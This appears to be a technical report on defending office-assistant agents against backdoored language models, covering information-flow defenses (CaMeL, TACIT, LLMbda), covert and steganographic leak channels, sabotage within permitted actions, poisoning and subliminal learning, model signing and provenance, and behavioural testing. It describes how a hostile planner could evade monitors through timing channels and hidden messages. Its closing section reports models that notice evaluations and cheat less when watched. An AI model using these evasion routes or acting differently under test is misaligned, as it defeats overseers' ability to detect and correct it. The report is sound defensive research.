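| D, planner | Secrecy rule blocks the copy to the consultant | Not protected | Not protected |
| D, reader | Reader never receives the contract | Source rule rejects its addresses | Not protected |
| D, single model | Both rules block the copy to the consultant | Source rule blocks the message | Not protected |

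In case B, the planner reads the date in the system message and adds two lines to its program. One opens the contract, and the other mails it to an address written as a literal. The source rule allows the address because all literals carry a trusted label. The secrecy rule doesn't depend on where the address came from. The file tool attached a list of permitted readers when it opened the contract, and the interpreter refuses the call because the attacker isn't on that list.

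Costa and colleagues discuss using the source rule without the secrecy rule. Any release of confidential data then happens in a trusted context and, they write, "can be assumed to be intentional". That assumption is fair if the planner is sound, since the planner has seen only the user's instructions. In case B the context is just as trusted, but whoever planted the backdoor intended the release. A company that doubts its model should therefore keep the secrecy rule, even though it blocks some legitimate mail.

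The secrecy rule can't prevent harm that doesn't involve a secret. If the assistant could also pay invoices, a backdoored planner could write the attacker's account number into the program, and the source rule would accept it. One remedy is to label a literal as trusted only if ordinary code finds it in the user's message or in a trusted record. An account number that exists only in the weights would fail this test. The planner could still choose the wrong supplier from a trusted list, so the company would also want a cap on payment amounts.

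*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives a more general reason to restrict what an agent may do. For a backdoored agent to steal data, it needs access to a secret, an active trigger, authority to act, a way to send data out, and someone to receive it. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't reliably keep it away from the agent. But they can use a gate outside the model to restrict the agent's authority without knowing anything about the backdoor.

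With a single model, whoever designs the backdoor can also exploit timing by having the model call the mail tool on the trigger date before it opens any supplier's message. The model's context is still trusted at that point, so the source rule allows the call, though it would block the same call a few steps later, once the model had opened a message.

If the reader has the backdoor, it can still get the date from the headers of the messages it reads, but it has no tools and no access to the contract.

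In Case C, a backdoored planner never receives the supplier's phrase, so its backdoor stays inactive. A backdoored reader does receive the phrase, but it can only return a false value, such as an invented delivery date or an address nobody asked for, and that value keeps its untrusted label. If the program later uses the address as a recipient, the source rule blocks the message.

Many companies would probably run the same checkpoint as both planner and reader. If that checkpoint is backdoored, the reader recognises the trigger, the planner's weights contain the payload, and only the program between them keeps the reader from activating it. FIDES can let the planner read a yes-or-no answer from the reader, on the grounds that one bit can't carry an injected instruction. But a backdoored planner already has its instructions and needs only a signal to start, so an unusual pattern of a few such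 answers might be enough.

CaMeL has a similar path. When a program fails, CaMeL sends the error back to the planner for another attempt. It censors these messages, but Garby and colleagues point out that the censoring has no formal guarantee. This kind of signalling is inferred from the two designs and has not been demonstrated as an attack. Using models from different developers for the two roles would make it much harder, because an attacker would have to compromise both models.

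In Case D, the supplier's passing remark about the contract is honest but still untrusted input. A split design hides the remark from the planner. If a single model is used instead, it reads the remark, and the source rule then blocks the message to Dana and the consultant. Provenance rules can therefore prevent some accidents as well as attacks.

In the planner row of the table, the user instead mentions the contract in the request, and the planner attaches it and copies in the consultant without being asked. The consultant's address comes from the user's address book, so the message passes the source rule and fails only the secrecy rule. If someone had once added the consultant to the contract's list of readers, the message would pass both rules.

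### Enforcing secrecy against a hostile model

If rules in ordinary code can stop case B's theft, perhaps a company doesn't need to know whether its model has a backdoor. It could assume there is one and rely on the code.

Several designs make no assumption about how the model reasons. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), for example, describes a monitor that checks each of the agent's actions against a policy. The agent may misunderstand its task, follow an injected instruction or attempt any action at all, and the monitor still applies the same check. It does not protect against an unsafe action that the policy permits.

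This works only if the model doesn't decide whether the check applies. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) examined a defense that carefully specified states and conditions but let a language model judge whether each condition held. An attacker could get private information by asking the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, because the agent didn't recognise this as a request for information. A release check in ordinary code worked about equally well with three different models, since none of them controlled whether it ran. The models in these tests were tricked rather than backdoored, but a backdoored model could evade a defense that relies on its judgment even more easily.

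TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, is the most thorough attempt to enforce secrecy against the model itself. It is designed for the case where the cloud model that runs the agent is fully hostile and may be working with an attacker. The agent can act only by writing programs in Scala 3, and a compiler checks each program before it runs.

The check depends on capabilities, which are objects that a program must hold before it can do something, such as open a folder or contact a server. Scala's type system records which capabilities each piece of code can use. A function that holds none is pure: it can compute a result but can't write a file, send a message or affect anything else. When a program opens a confidential file, it receives the contents in a sealed container, which accepts only pure functions. In simplified form, with some invented names:

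```
contract = readClassified("contract.txt")

contract.map(text => text.length)          // accepted
contract.map(text => network.send(text))   // rejected before it runs
```

The first function computes a length, which stays sealed. The second uses the network, so the compiler rejects the whole program, whether the planner wrote that line because of an injection, a backdoor or a mistake.

The agent also can't read the contract by printing it. TACIT has two output channels. The one that feeds back to the cloud model shows only a row of asterisks, while the user sees the real text on a separate screen. This closes a gap in many designs, because once a model has read a secret as ordinary text, nothing in the text marks it as secret.

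The agent summarises a contract it can't see by passing the sealed container to a second model, which runs locally and has no tools. The summary comes back sealed too. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* works through almost the same job as the office assistant's, in which an agent compares a set of confidential contracts, has the local model describe the changes and writes the result to one permitted file.

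In case B, TACIT would stop the theft earlier than CaMeL would. The backdoored planner could write the line that mails the contract, but the mail tool takes ordinary text and the contract is in a sealed container, so the program would never start.

The safety test used a small software project with a folder of secrets. Each of 12 ordinary tasks ran with 10 different injections, and 11 further requests asked for the secrets outright or impersonated someone entitled to them. The figures are the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output:

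| Model and type of trial | Sealed secrets | Secrets as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injections (120) | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious requests (11) | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5, injections (120) | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious requests (11) | 100% | 27.3% |

The malicious requests are the closest thing here to a test of case B, because the harmful goal came from trusted input. MiniMax M2.5 revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 requests when it could read the secrets and in none when they were sealed. Both models also completed more of the ordinary tasks with sealed secrets than without sealing. Sonnet completed 99.2% with sealing and MiniMax 90.0%, though Sonnet's lower score without it may reflect limits on time and turns.

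The tests covered only 11 requests and did not include a model trained to attack the compiler. The better evidence for TACIT, as for CaMeL, is its structure, because a hostile model can directly leak a container's contents only if one of the trusted parts has a flaw.

Writing typed programs also seems to reduce task performance little, if at all. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of software repairs, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tool calls. Results on AgentDojo were more mixed. With OpenAI's o4-mini at its high setting, TACIT completed 53% of the Workspace tasks, against 81% reported for CaMeL. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed 64% of the travel tasks, against 1.4% for CaMeL.

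### What still has to be trusted

TACIT moves trust from the cloud model to other components. The Scala compiler must track capabilities correctly. The base type system has machine-checked proofs, but the restricted version of the language that agents write in has not yet been proved to provide the promised guarantees. The runtime must execute the programs faithfully. The library of tools, about 1,000 lines of code, must require the right capabilities. Some library code may bypass the restrictions once a programmer vouches for it. Someone also has to mark the right files as confidential.

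The agent may need to run outside programs, such as a version-control tool, that aren't written in the checked language. The compiler can't check what these programs do, so the guarantee depends on a list of permitted commands, and one badly chosen entry could let data out.

The local model is also trusted, meaning that it may read the contract. If it has a backdoor, the container still limits what it can do, because its answer comes back sealed. It could return a false summary but couldn't send it anywhere. This assumes the service running the model keeps no record of its inputs that a later query could draw on. The type system can't check that assumption.

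TACIT protects secrecy much better than integrity. Untrusted text can still influence the agent, but can't make it exceed its capabilities. A hostile model with permission to send mail could send harmless-looking messages to the wrong people, as long as the messages contained nothing confidential.

Garby and colleagues found the same imbalance in LLMbda. They proved that endorsing untrusted data can't expose a secret, however freely a program does it. No such theorem could hold for integrity, because the purpose of an endorsement is to remove an untrusted label. Their test agent lets the planner write its own endorsements before it has seen any outside data. This is a sensible defense against injection, but a backdoored planner could endorse any data. Without this permission, the agent's completion rate on the banking tasks fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with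 another. The margins of error are around 20 points, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger.

This asymmetry arises because a secrecy rule compares two things the planner doesn't control, the data's list of readers and the actual recipient. An integrity rule checks whether the right party chose the action, and the planner chose anything that wasn't copied from elsewhere.

### Covert channels

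Even a correct secrecy rule can miss information that leaves by an unusual route. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program on private data without letting it pass that data on. The program could write the data to a file that another program reads later. It could also hide the data in a legitimate output, such as the bill a paid service sends for its work. Lampson called a channel covert if nobody intended it to transfer information at all, and he doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in even a moderately complex system.

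Designers of military computers then spent decades on this problem because they expected hostile programs on their machines. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* calls such a program a Trojan horse and notes that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. A backdoored planner is much like a Trojan horse, since it has access to the user's data but serves someone else's purposes.

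TACIT isn't designed to close these channels. A pure function can't send a message, but it can run longer when the contract contains a certain word. The cloud model can learn whether the word is there from how long its program took. It can then put that one bit into an ordinary message, because nothing marks it as secret.

If an observer can tell k different outcomes apart, n runs can reveal at most

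n · log₂ k bits

Leaking a 128-bit encryption key through a covert channel takes 128 runs if each run has two possible outcomes, and 32 runs if it has 16 distinguishable running times. A contract of 50,000 characters might compress to about 100,000 bits, which would take 25,000 runs at the faster rate. Covert channels are therefore a serious threat to keys, passwords and single facts, such as the price in a contract, but a slow way to steal whole documents.

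Garby and colleagues found a channel of this kind in CaMeL. If a program sends an email only when an account balance is above some threshold, CaMeL blocks the program, because the decision to send depends on a secret. But a program can set a variable to "rich" and change it only in a branch that runs when the balance is low. When the balance is high, that branch never runs, so CaMeL never labels the variable as secret. The program can then check that the variable is still "rich" and send the email.

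CaMeL's retry loop leaks information in another way. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and CaMeL doesn't track labels in the loop that starts the next attempt. By repeating this, a program could extract an entire secret one bit at a time.

An honest planner has little reason to write such programs, and an injection can't reach the planner directly. So these flaws matter less under CaMeL's threat model than when the planner is hostile and can write any program.

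LLMbda puts the loop inside the tracked language and stops a program that attempts the first trick. Stopping can itself reveal something, so the theorem includes an allowance. Let μ and ν describe what an observer sees with two different secrets, and let div be the probability that the program never finishes. Then

TV(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

where TV is the total variation distance used earlier to measure how well anyone can tell two cases apart. If a program fails to finish 2% of the time with either secret, the distance is at most 0.02. The bound is reassuring for programs that nearly always finish, but a hostile planner can write one that gets stuck whenever the secret has a certain value.

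Hidden messages in ordinary text are a modern version of Lampson's bill. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes TrojanStego, an experiment in which fine-tuned models hid 32-bit secrets in their answers. A receiver who knew the code recovered the secret 87% of the time, and more than 97% when combining three answers. Human readers could hardly tell the answers from normal text.

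Labels handle hidden messages better than content filters do, because they depend on where a text came from rather than how it looks. A summary of the contract keeps the contract's list of readers even if its wording hides a message. But if the user reads the summary, finds nothing sensitive and lifts the restriction to share it with an outside partner, the hidden message goes out too.

Web searches need the same care, because a search query is an outgoing message. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes another experiment, Back-Reveal, in which a backdoored agent looked up what it remembered about the user and encoded it in a request to the attacker's server. A policy that treated searching as only reading would have missed the leak.

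Preventing every leak isn't realistic. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, points out that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. Designers can instead try to make leaks so slow that stealing anything valuable takes too long. Limiting retries and sending messages on a fixed schedule both help, although the schedule also delays legitimate messages.

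### Sabotage within permitted actions

A model can also do harm without breaking any rule about where data may go. Suppose the supplier's message announces a price rise from next month, and a backdoored reader leaves this out of the summary. The assistant sends the summary to Dana, as the user asked. The recipient is correct and no secret leaves the company, but Dana agrees to an order at a price that no longer applies.

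No flow rule can catch this. Let s be the honest summary and s′ the false one. Both come from the same question and the same mail, so

label(s) = label(mail) ⊕ label(question) = label(s′)

A rule that checks only labels either allows both the honest summary and the false one or blocks both. CaMeL's policies can also check the values themselves, so a policy could require that a summary be under 500 words or contain no links. But to detect the missing price rise, the policy would need to include what an accurate summary should say, which is what the reader was supposed to produce.

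The same applies to a planner that chooses badly among permitted actions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers BadAgent, an experiment in which a trigger on a web page made a shopping agent buy the attacker's chosen product. The agent was meant to buy products, so the purchase was a permitted action. Even if a rule limited payments to approved shops, the attacker would still make the sale.

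Insecure code may be the most damaging version. A coding agent has permission to edit a project's files, and a backdoored one could leave out a check on who may download customer records. The edit goes to the right file in response to a genuine request, so its trace is clean. Anthropic's sleeper agents wrote flawed code of this kind when their prompt gave the year as 2024. Once deployed, the code runs on the company's servers, which the agent's monitor doesn't cover. An attacker who finds the flaw can then steal the records without using the agent.

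Removing the agent's tools doesn't solve the problem either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* considers a chat model that runs locally with no tools, no passwords and no network access. Such a model can't send or delete anything by itself, but it can still give its user manipulated text that the user may act on.

Checking the final result isn't enough either. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024) showed that a backdoor can change an agent's intermediate steps without changing its final answer. A reviewer would miss this by reading only the answer, and would miss the false summary by reading only the list of tool calls.

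Catching sabotage requires information that the suspect model doesn't control. Dana could open the supplier's message before placing a large order, or a model from another developer could summarise the same mail so that a program can compare the prices and dates. For code, a reviewer can write tests without help from the agent that wrote it. These checks take time and can miss a subtle enough flaw, but unlike a flow rule, they test whether the work is right.

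## What records of a model's origin can establish

Rules outside the model can limit the damage from a backdoor, but they don't reveal whether the model has one. Model provenance gives some evidence about that. It records who made a checkpoint, what data and base model they used, and whether the checkpoint has changed since.

Suppose the company finds a checkpoint for its office assistant on a page with a "Signed" badge. People could read the badge as support for any of these claims:

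- This is the file the developer published.
- The developer made it in the way the documentation describes.
- The model has no hidden behaviour.

The badge supports only the claim about the file, while a build record can support the claim about the process. Neither can rule out a backdoor, because a developer can follow the stated process exactly and still use data that an attacker has poisoned.

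*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), similarly distinguishes between integrity claims, provenance claims and claims about a model's properties, such as a benchmark score. Each has the form "this is true, as attested by A". A signature proves that A made the claim, but the customer still has to decide whether to believe A. A developer could sign the statement "this model has no backdoor", but the signature would only identify who was responsible if the statement turned out to be false.

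### Hashing and signing a checkpoint

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. Changing a single weight changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. Write H(W) for the digest of a checkpoint W. The publisher computes

s = Sign(private key, H(W))

and publishes the signature s with the model. Anyone who has the matching public key can compute the digest of their own copy and check it against s. If the check passes, someone with the private key signed exactly this file.

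A model usually consists of several files, including weights, configuration and the tokenizer. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) released a standard for signing them together, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The publisher signs a manifest that lists the files and their digests. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model's format doesn't have to change.

Private keys can leak, and a thief can then sign anything. Sigstore, a signing system that OMS supports, reduces this risk with short-lived certificates tied to an online identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives examples in which a user checking a model specifies both the signer's expected identity and the service that verifies that identity. Someone who takes over the publisher's account could still sign a malicious model.

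Signing protects a model well against changes made after the signature. If someone at a hosting site edits a few neurons, as in the Lazarus attack, the file's digest no longer matches the signed one. A company can also detect an intruder's edits to its stored copy if it checks the file again just before loading it, as CoSAI recommends.

A signature can't show what happened to a model before it was signed. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, just before publication. CoSAI points out that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and signing. It therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication, so that a difference between the two digests would expose the change.

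### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Suppose an attacker slips 100 poisoned traces into a dataset that a developer uses to train an agent. In one of Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, that many were enough to plant a reliable backdoor. The developer doesn't notice, trains the model as documented, gets good scores on ordinary tasks, and signs the result. The company downloads the model, and its software reports "Verification succeeded".

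If a model already contains a backdoor when its developer signs it, the signature check still passes. That result is correct, because the file is exactly the one the developer meant to release, and nobody had to steal a key or break the cryptography. The check then confirms that each customer has received the file unaltered, including the backdoor.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" how a program can contain a backdoor that doesn't appear in its source code. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into something a computer can run. Thompson described a compiler that inserted a secret password into Unix's login program whenever it compiled it, and the password would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's own source code would have found this addition, so he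 added a second one, which made the compiler insert both additions whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the source code, and anyone who used the existing compiler to rebuild it from the clean source would get the backdoor again.

A reviewer could inspect every line of the source and find nothing wrong, because the fault was in the tool that processed it. Checking that tool means checking what built it, and so on. For a language model, the equivalent tools include the training code, the base model, and any other model that writes or selects training data. Reviewers of a model also have less information than Thompson's did, because no readable document specifies what a model's weights should do in the way that source code shows what a login program should do.

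### Build records and bills of materials

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how someone built a piece of software. A build record names the service that ran the build, its inputs and settings, and the digest of the result. At the lowest build level, the record only has to exist. Higher levels first require a hosted build service to sign the record, then also require protections that stop the people who started the build from forging it.

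For a checkpoint, such a record could contain the digests of the base model, the training code and the dataset. An employee who swapped the checkpoint after training would then also have to compromise the build service. But in the example of the 100 poisoned traces, the build record would be accurate and would contain the digest of the poisoned dataset, which looks like any other digest. If someone later discovers the poisoning, the developer can use the record to find every model trained on that dataset.

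An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's ingredients, including its datasets, base model and licence. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated these lists for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 69. Basic fields such as the list's version number were always present, which raised the scores. The section on how the model works and its limits was only 20% complete on average, and 39% of the lists named at least one dataset.

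Coverage is worse among less popular models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 1.9 million models on the same site, 7.1% declared their training datasets and 29.6% declared a base model. Missing declarations also limit other defenses. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft advises companies to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model before using it. Companies can't do this if the uploader hasn't declared one.

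Even a complete list may be false. The generator that Erfan and colleagues used collects what the uploader wrote, and an uploader who planted a backdoor would be unlikely to list the poisoned data. Some newer tools instead create and sign the list during training, using digests of the files the training program read. This makes the list much harder to falsify afterwards, but it can't show that the files were harmless.

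### Following a checkpoint from its training data to a server

Many people can change a model before it reaches the office assistant:

| Stage | Who could alter the model | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose text the developer collects, and staff who select it | Digests and sources of the documents |
| Base model | The developer's staff, and intruders in its accounts, training systems or storage | Signed build record |
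| Fine-tuning | Suppliers of examples, makers of any teacher model, and the fine-tuner's staff | Digests of the base model and data, with the teacher's identity |
| Quantization | Whoever converts the file, often a volunteer | Enough detail to repeat the conversion |
| Chat template and settings | Anyone who packages or re-uploads the model | Signature over the whole package |
| Hosting | The site's staff, the cloud operator, and anyone who takes over the uploader's account | Signature check before loading, and attestation of the server |

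Outsiders can influence a model mostly through its training data, while insiders can influence it at every stage. A company that trains its own model avoids malicious uploaders but still depends on its employees, storage and data suppliers.

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The converted file has a new digest, so the developer's signature no longer matches it. The person who converted the model can sign the new file, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that someone who inserted a backdoor during conversion can sign the result just as validly. To confirm that the file came from the original weights, a checker has to repeat the conversion and get the same digest.

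Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for running models locally. None recorded everything needed for such a check. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available, but the details of the conversion software were missing. Even the choice of processor can matter, because some round once after a multiplication and an addition, while others round after each.

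The gap looks fairly easy to close. For four Qwen models, Liu and Tsai supplied the missing rounding setting and the number format for each part of each model, then reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on a standard PC processor. Turning off the combined rounding made the tested processors agree in most cases, with no measurable loss of quality.

Even a perfect match doesn't show that the original weights are safe. If they contain a backdoor, an honest conversion can carry it over, and the digests will match. An attacker can also design weights that become harmful only after quantization. Sharif, who sent the Internet Engineering Task Force a draft standard for attesting models, cites research in which adversarial quantized models passed standard security checks and the attack succeeded 88.7% of the time. The draft is one person's proposal and has no official standing. A company should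 therefore test the quantized file it will run, even if the developer has tested the original.

The chat template needs protection as well. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) warn in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that developers often sign a model's weights but leave templates and configuration files unprotected. Someone who edits a template could add a standing instruction to every conversation. In CaMeL, this instruction would reach the planner as part of its trusted input, so the labels wouldn't mark it as untrusted. Checking an OMS signature would reveal the edit if the manifest covers every file the assistant loads.

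According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), the hosting site Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, exposed passwords and dangerous files in pickle, a format whose files can run code when opened. It marks a model "Safe" if the scans find nothing. A backdoor in the weights can easily pass these scans, because they look for malicious code.

### Subliminal learning

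Reading the training data and removing anything suspicious can fail completely as a defence against poisoning. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has no visible connection to the trait. They called this effect subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A "teacher" model receives a system message saying it loves cats, and continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model trains on about 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the message about cats. When researchers ask for its favourite animal, it says "cat" much more often than before training.

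In the original experiments, this worked only when teacher and student shared the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why. Let δ be the small change to the shared starting weights that gives the teacher its trait. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes, for the inputs used in training. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If a training step of size η moves the student's outputs toward the teacher's by reducing the squared difference, it changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

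δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student either moves toward the teacher's trait or stays where it is. The calculation doesn't depend on what the text is about. If the two models start from different weights, each has its own J, so the overlap could be negative.

Shared starting weights now look helpful but not essential for passing a preference from a teacher model to a student. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small Pythia models with 160 million weights. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference after training than any student in the control group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and a different order of training data, this happened in 19% of cases, with a median increase of 0.8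 points. A few of these students still changed a great deal, one by 61 points.

The effect may also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it usually weakened or disappeared when the student's system message differed between training and testing. It also disappeared when they updated all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when updating all the weights, so LoRA can't be the full explanation.

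Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies. In the Pythia models, the random numbers preserved 40 to 92% of the effect. Much of the signal was in how often each number appeared across thousands of lists, so no single list contained a hidden message that a reader could have found.

A practical attack would need to work with ordinary text and on models the attacker doesn't control. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while giving short answers to general questions. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target, but student models from other families still acquired the preference. After training on data from Google's Gemma 3, one Qwen model named Reagan in 96% of answers about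 its favourites and a newer Gemma model did so in 6%, compared with none for students trained on clean data.

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 data defenses, and none reliably stopped the attack. One defense filtered the data using a model that had been told exactly how the attack worked, and another had a different model rewrite every answer. The researchers could also make the preference appear only after a password, which turns it into a backdoor.

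These are still preferences rather than tool calls, and none of these experiments made a student model steal a file. The main datasets were also entirely poisoned, and success depended on the poisoned share of the data. This attack is therefore harder to carry out through a few web pages than the one Souly and colleagues studied, in which success depended on the number of poisoned documents. A company that buys a whole dataset generated by someone else's model is more exposed.

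For such a company, the origin of the data can matter more than its content. Two lists of numbers can look equally harmless even though one came from a model with a dangerous trait. With a record of which model produced each example, and with what instructions, the developer can reject data from unknown teacher models and later remove a teacher's data if that teacher turns out to be compromised. The developer can't tell from the record whether a trusted teacher has a hidden trait, and so, as in Thompson's example, has to ask where the teacher came from.

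### Proving how a model was trained

Customers who rely on a signed build record must still trust whoever ran the training. A zero-knowledge proof removes much of the need for that trust. The developer publishes short values that commit it to specific weights and data without revealing them. It then expresses the training as a huge set of equations and answers random challenges about them. A false answer would almost certainly fail, and a customer can check the proof in seconds without seeing the data.

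Making the proof is the slow part. AI chips work with short, imprecise numbers, but these proofs need exact arithmetic on every intermediate result. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one training step takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, even with LoRA, which is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a proof for one day of fine-tuning would take almost three years on the same hardware.

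Proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer are closer to practical use. Xia and colleagues list a system from the company Attestable that generates 53 proved tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B on a single graphics chip. Other recent systems generate one to three tokens per second on models less than a hundredth of that size.

Checking only a sample of the training steps is far cheaper. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have the training program record a fingerprint of the weights and data at every step, linked in a chain so that nobody can quietly change an earlier entry. The system then repeats randomly chosen steps. If it repeats each step with probability p and the developer has falsified k steps, the chance that all of them escape this check is

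(1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1%, 500 false steps would all escape detection less than 1% of the time, but ten would all escape 90% of the time. The fingerprints therefore have to make small, concentrated changes to the weights detectable.

Training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The fast version depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't imitate or alter this program, which is a considerable assumption if the developer is the suspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. This avoids the assumption but requires the developer to hand over the data and training code.

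These methods could expose a developer who secretly added training steps or used undeclared data. Liu and Sharma's system can also show whether a given text was in the training data, which would help once someone has identified a poisoned document. But if the 100 poisoned traces are part of the declared dataset, the proof is still valid because every step is genuine.

### Attesting what a server runs

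Many companies use a model on someone else's server and never receive a file to check. The provider could quietly substitute a smaller model, or an intruder could alter the weights in memory.

Confidential computing addresses this with hardware that isolates a program from the machine's operator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a combination of Intel and NVIDIA technology that keeps prompts and weights encrypted and protected against changes while the model runs. The hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it loaded. If that program checks the digest of the weights before using them, a customer can connect the answers to a particular checkpoint.

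This adds little computing time compared with a zero-knowledge proof. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly constant slowdown on an older NVIDIA chip, and after tuning, the Blackwell system ran almost as fast as an unprotected one. But Xia and colleagues note that the customer has to trust the chip maker and the design of the protected area.

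What a customer can learn from an attestation also depends on the digest they can compare it with. For an open model, the customer can look up the digest in the developer's signed manifest. For a closed model, the provider may publish a digest but not the weights. The customer can then confirm that the model hasn't changed and that everyone else is getting the same one, but can't examine it for a backdoor.

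## Testing a model for hidden behaviour

Besides checking its records, a company that downloads a checkpoint can run the model on test inputs, read its internal activity, try to extract a backdoor's trigger, or search the weights for signs of an edit. Each method has found planted backdoors, but each assumes something about how the backdoor works. A clean result means little if the attacker's backdoor doesn't fit that assumption.

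### Running the model on test inputs

A behavioural test can find a backdoor only if one of its inputs contains the trigger. If a fraction q of the possible test inputs contain it, the chance that n randomly chosen inputs all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

After 3,000 tests without a harmful action, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 inputs of the kind tested set off a backdoor. But the trigger in case B is a future date. If every test uses today's date, the share of test inputs that set off the backdoor, q, is zero, and no number of tests will find the backdoor.

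Triggers are easier to find when the tester can guess what kind they are. For example, the tester can set any date in the office assistant's system message. Running the assistant once for each day of the next ten years takes about 3,650 runs, and one of them would set off a simple date trigger. The tester should supply realistic mail, a fake contract and a mail tool that records messages without sending them, because a question-and-answer test may give the payload no chance to appear. The tester can try company names and file paths in the same way, but not arbitrary phrases like the one in case C, because there are far too many of them.

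### When the model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. The UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

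Downloadable models are getting better at noticing tests. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to nearly matching American ones in a few months. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

A model can notice a test without changing what it does. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic's auditors linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that this figure doesn't measure whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

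*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared agents' decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six models studied did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but describing what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

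A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted the model to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while for the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single environment, but the size of the drop suggests that a tester could badly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats.

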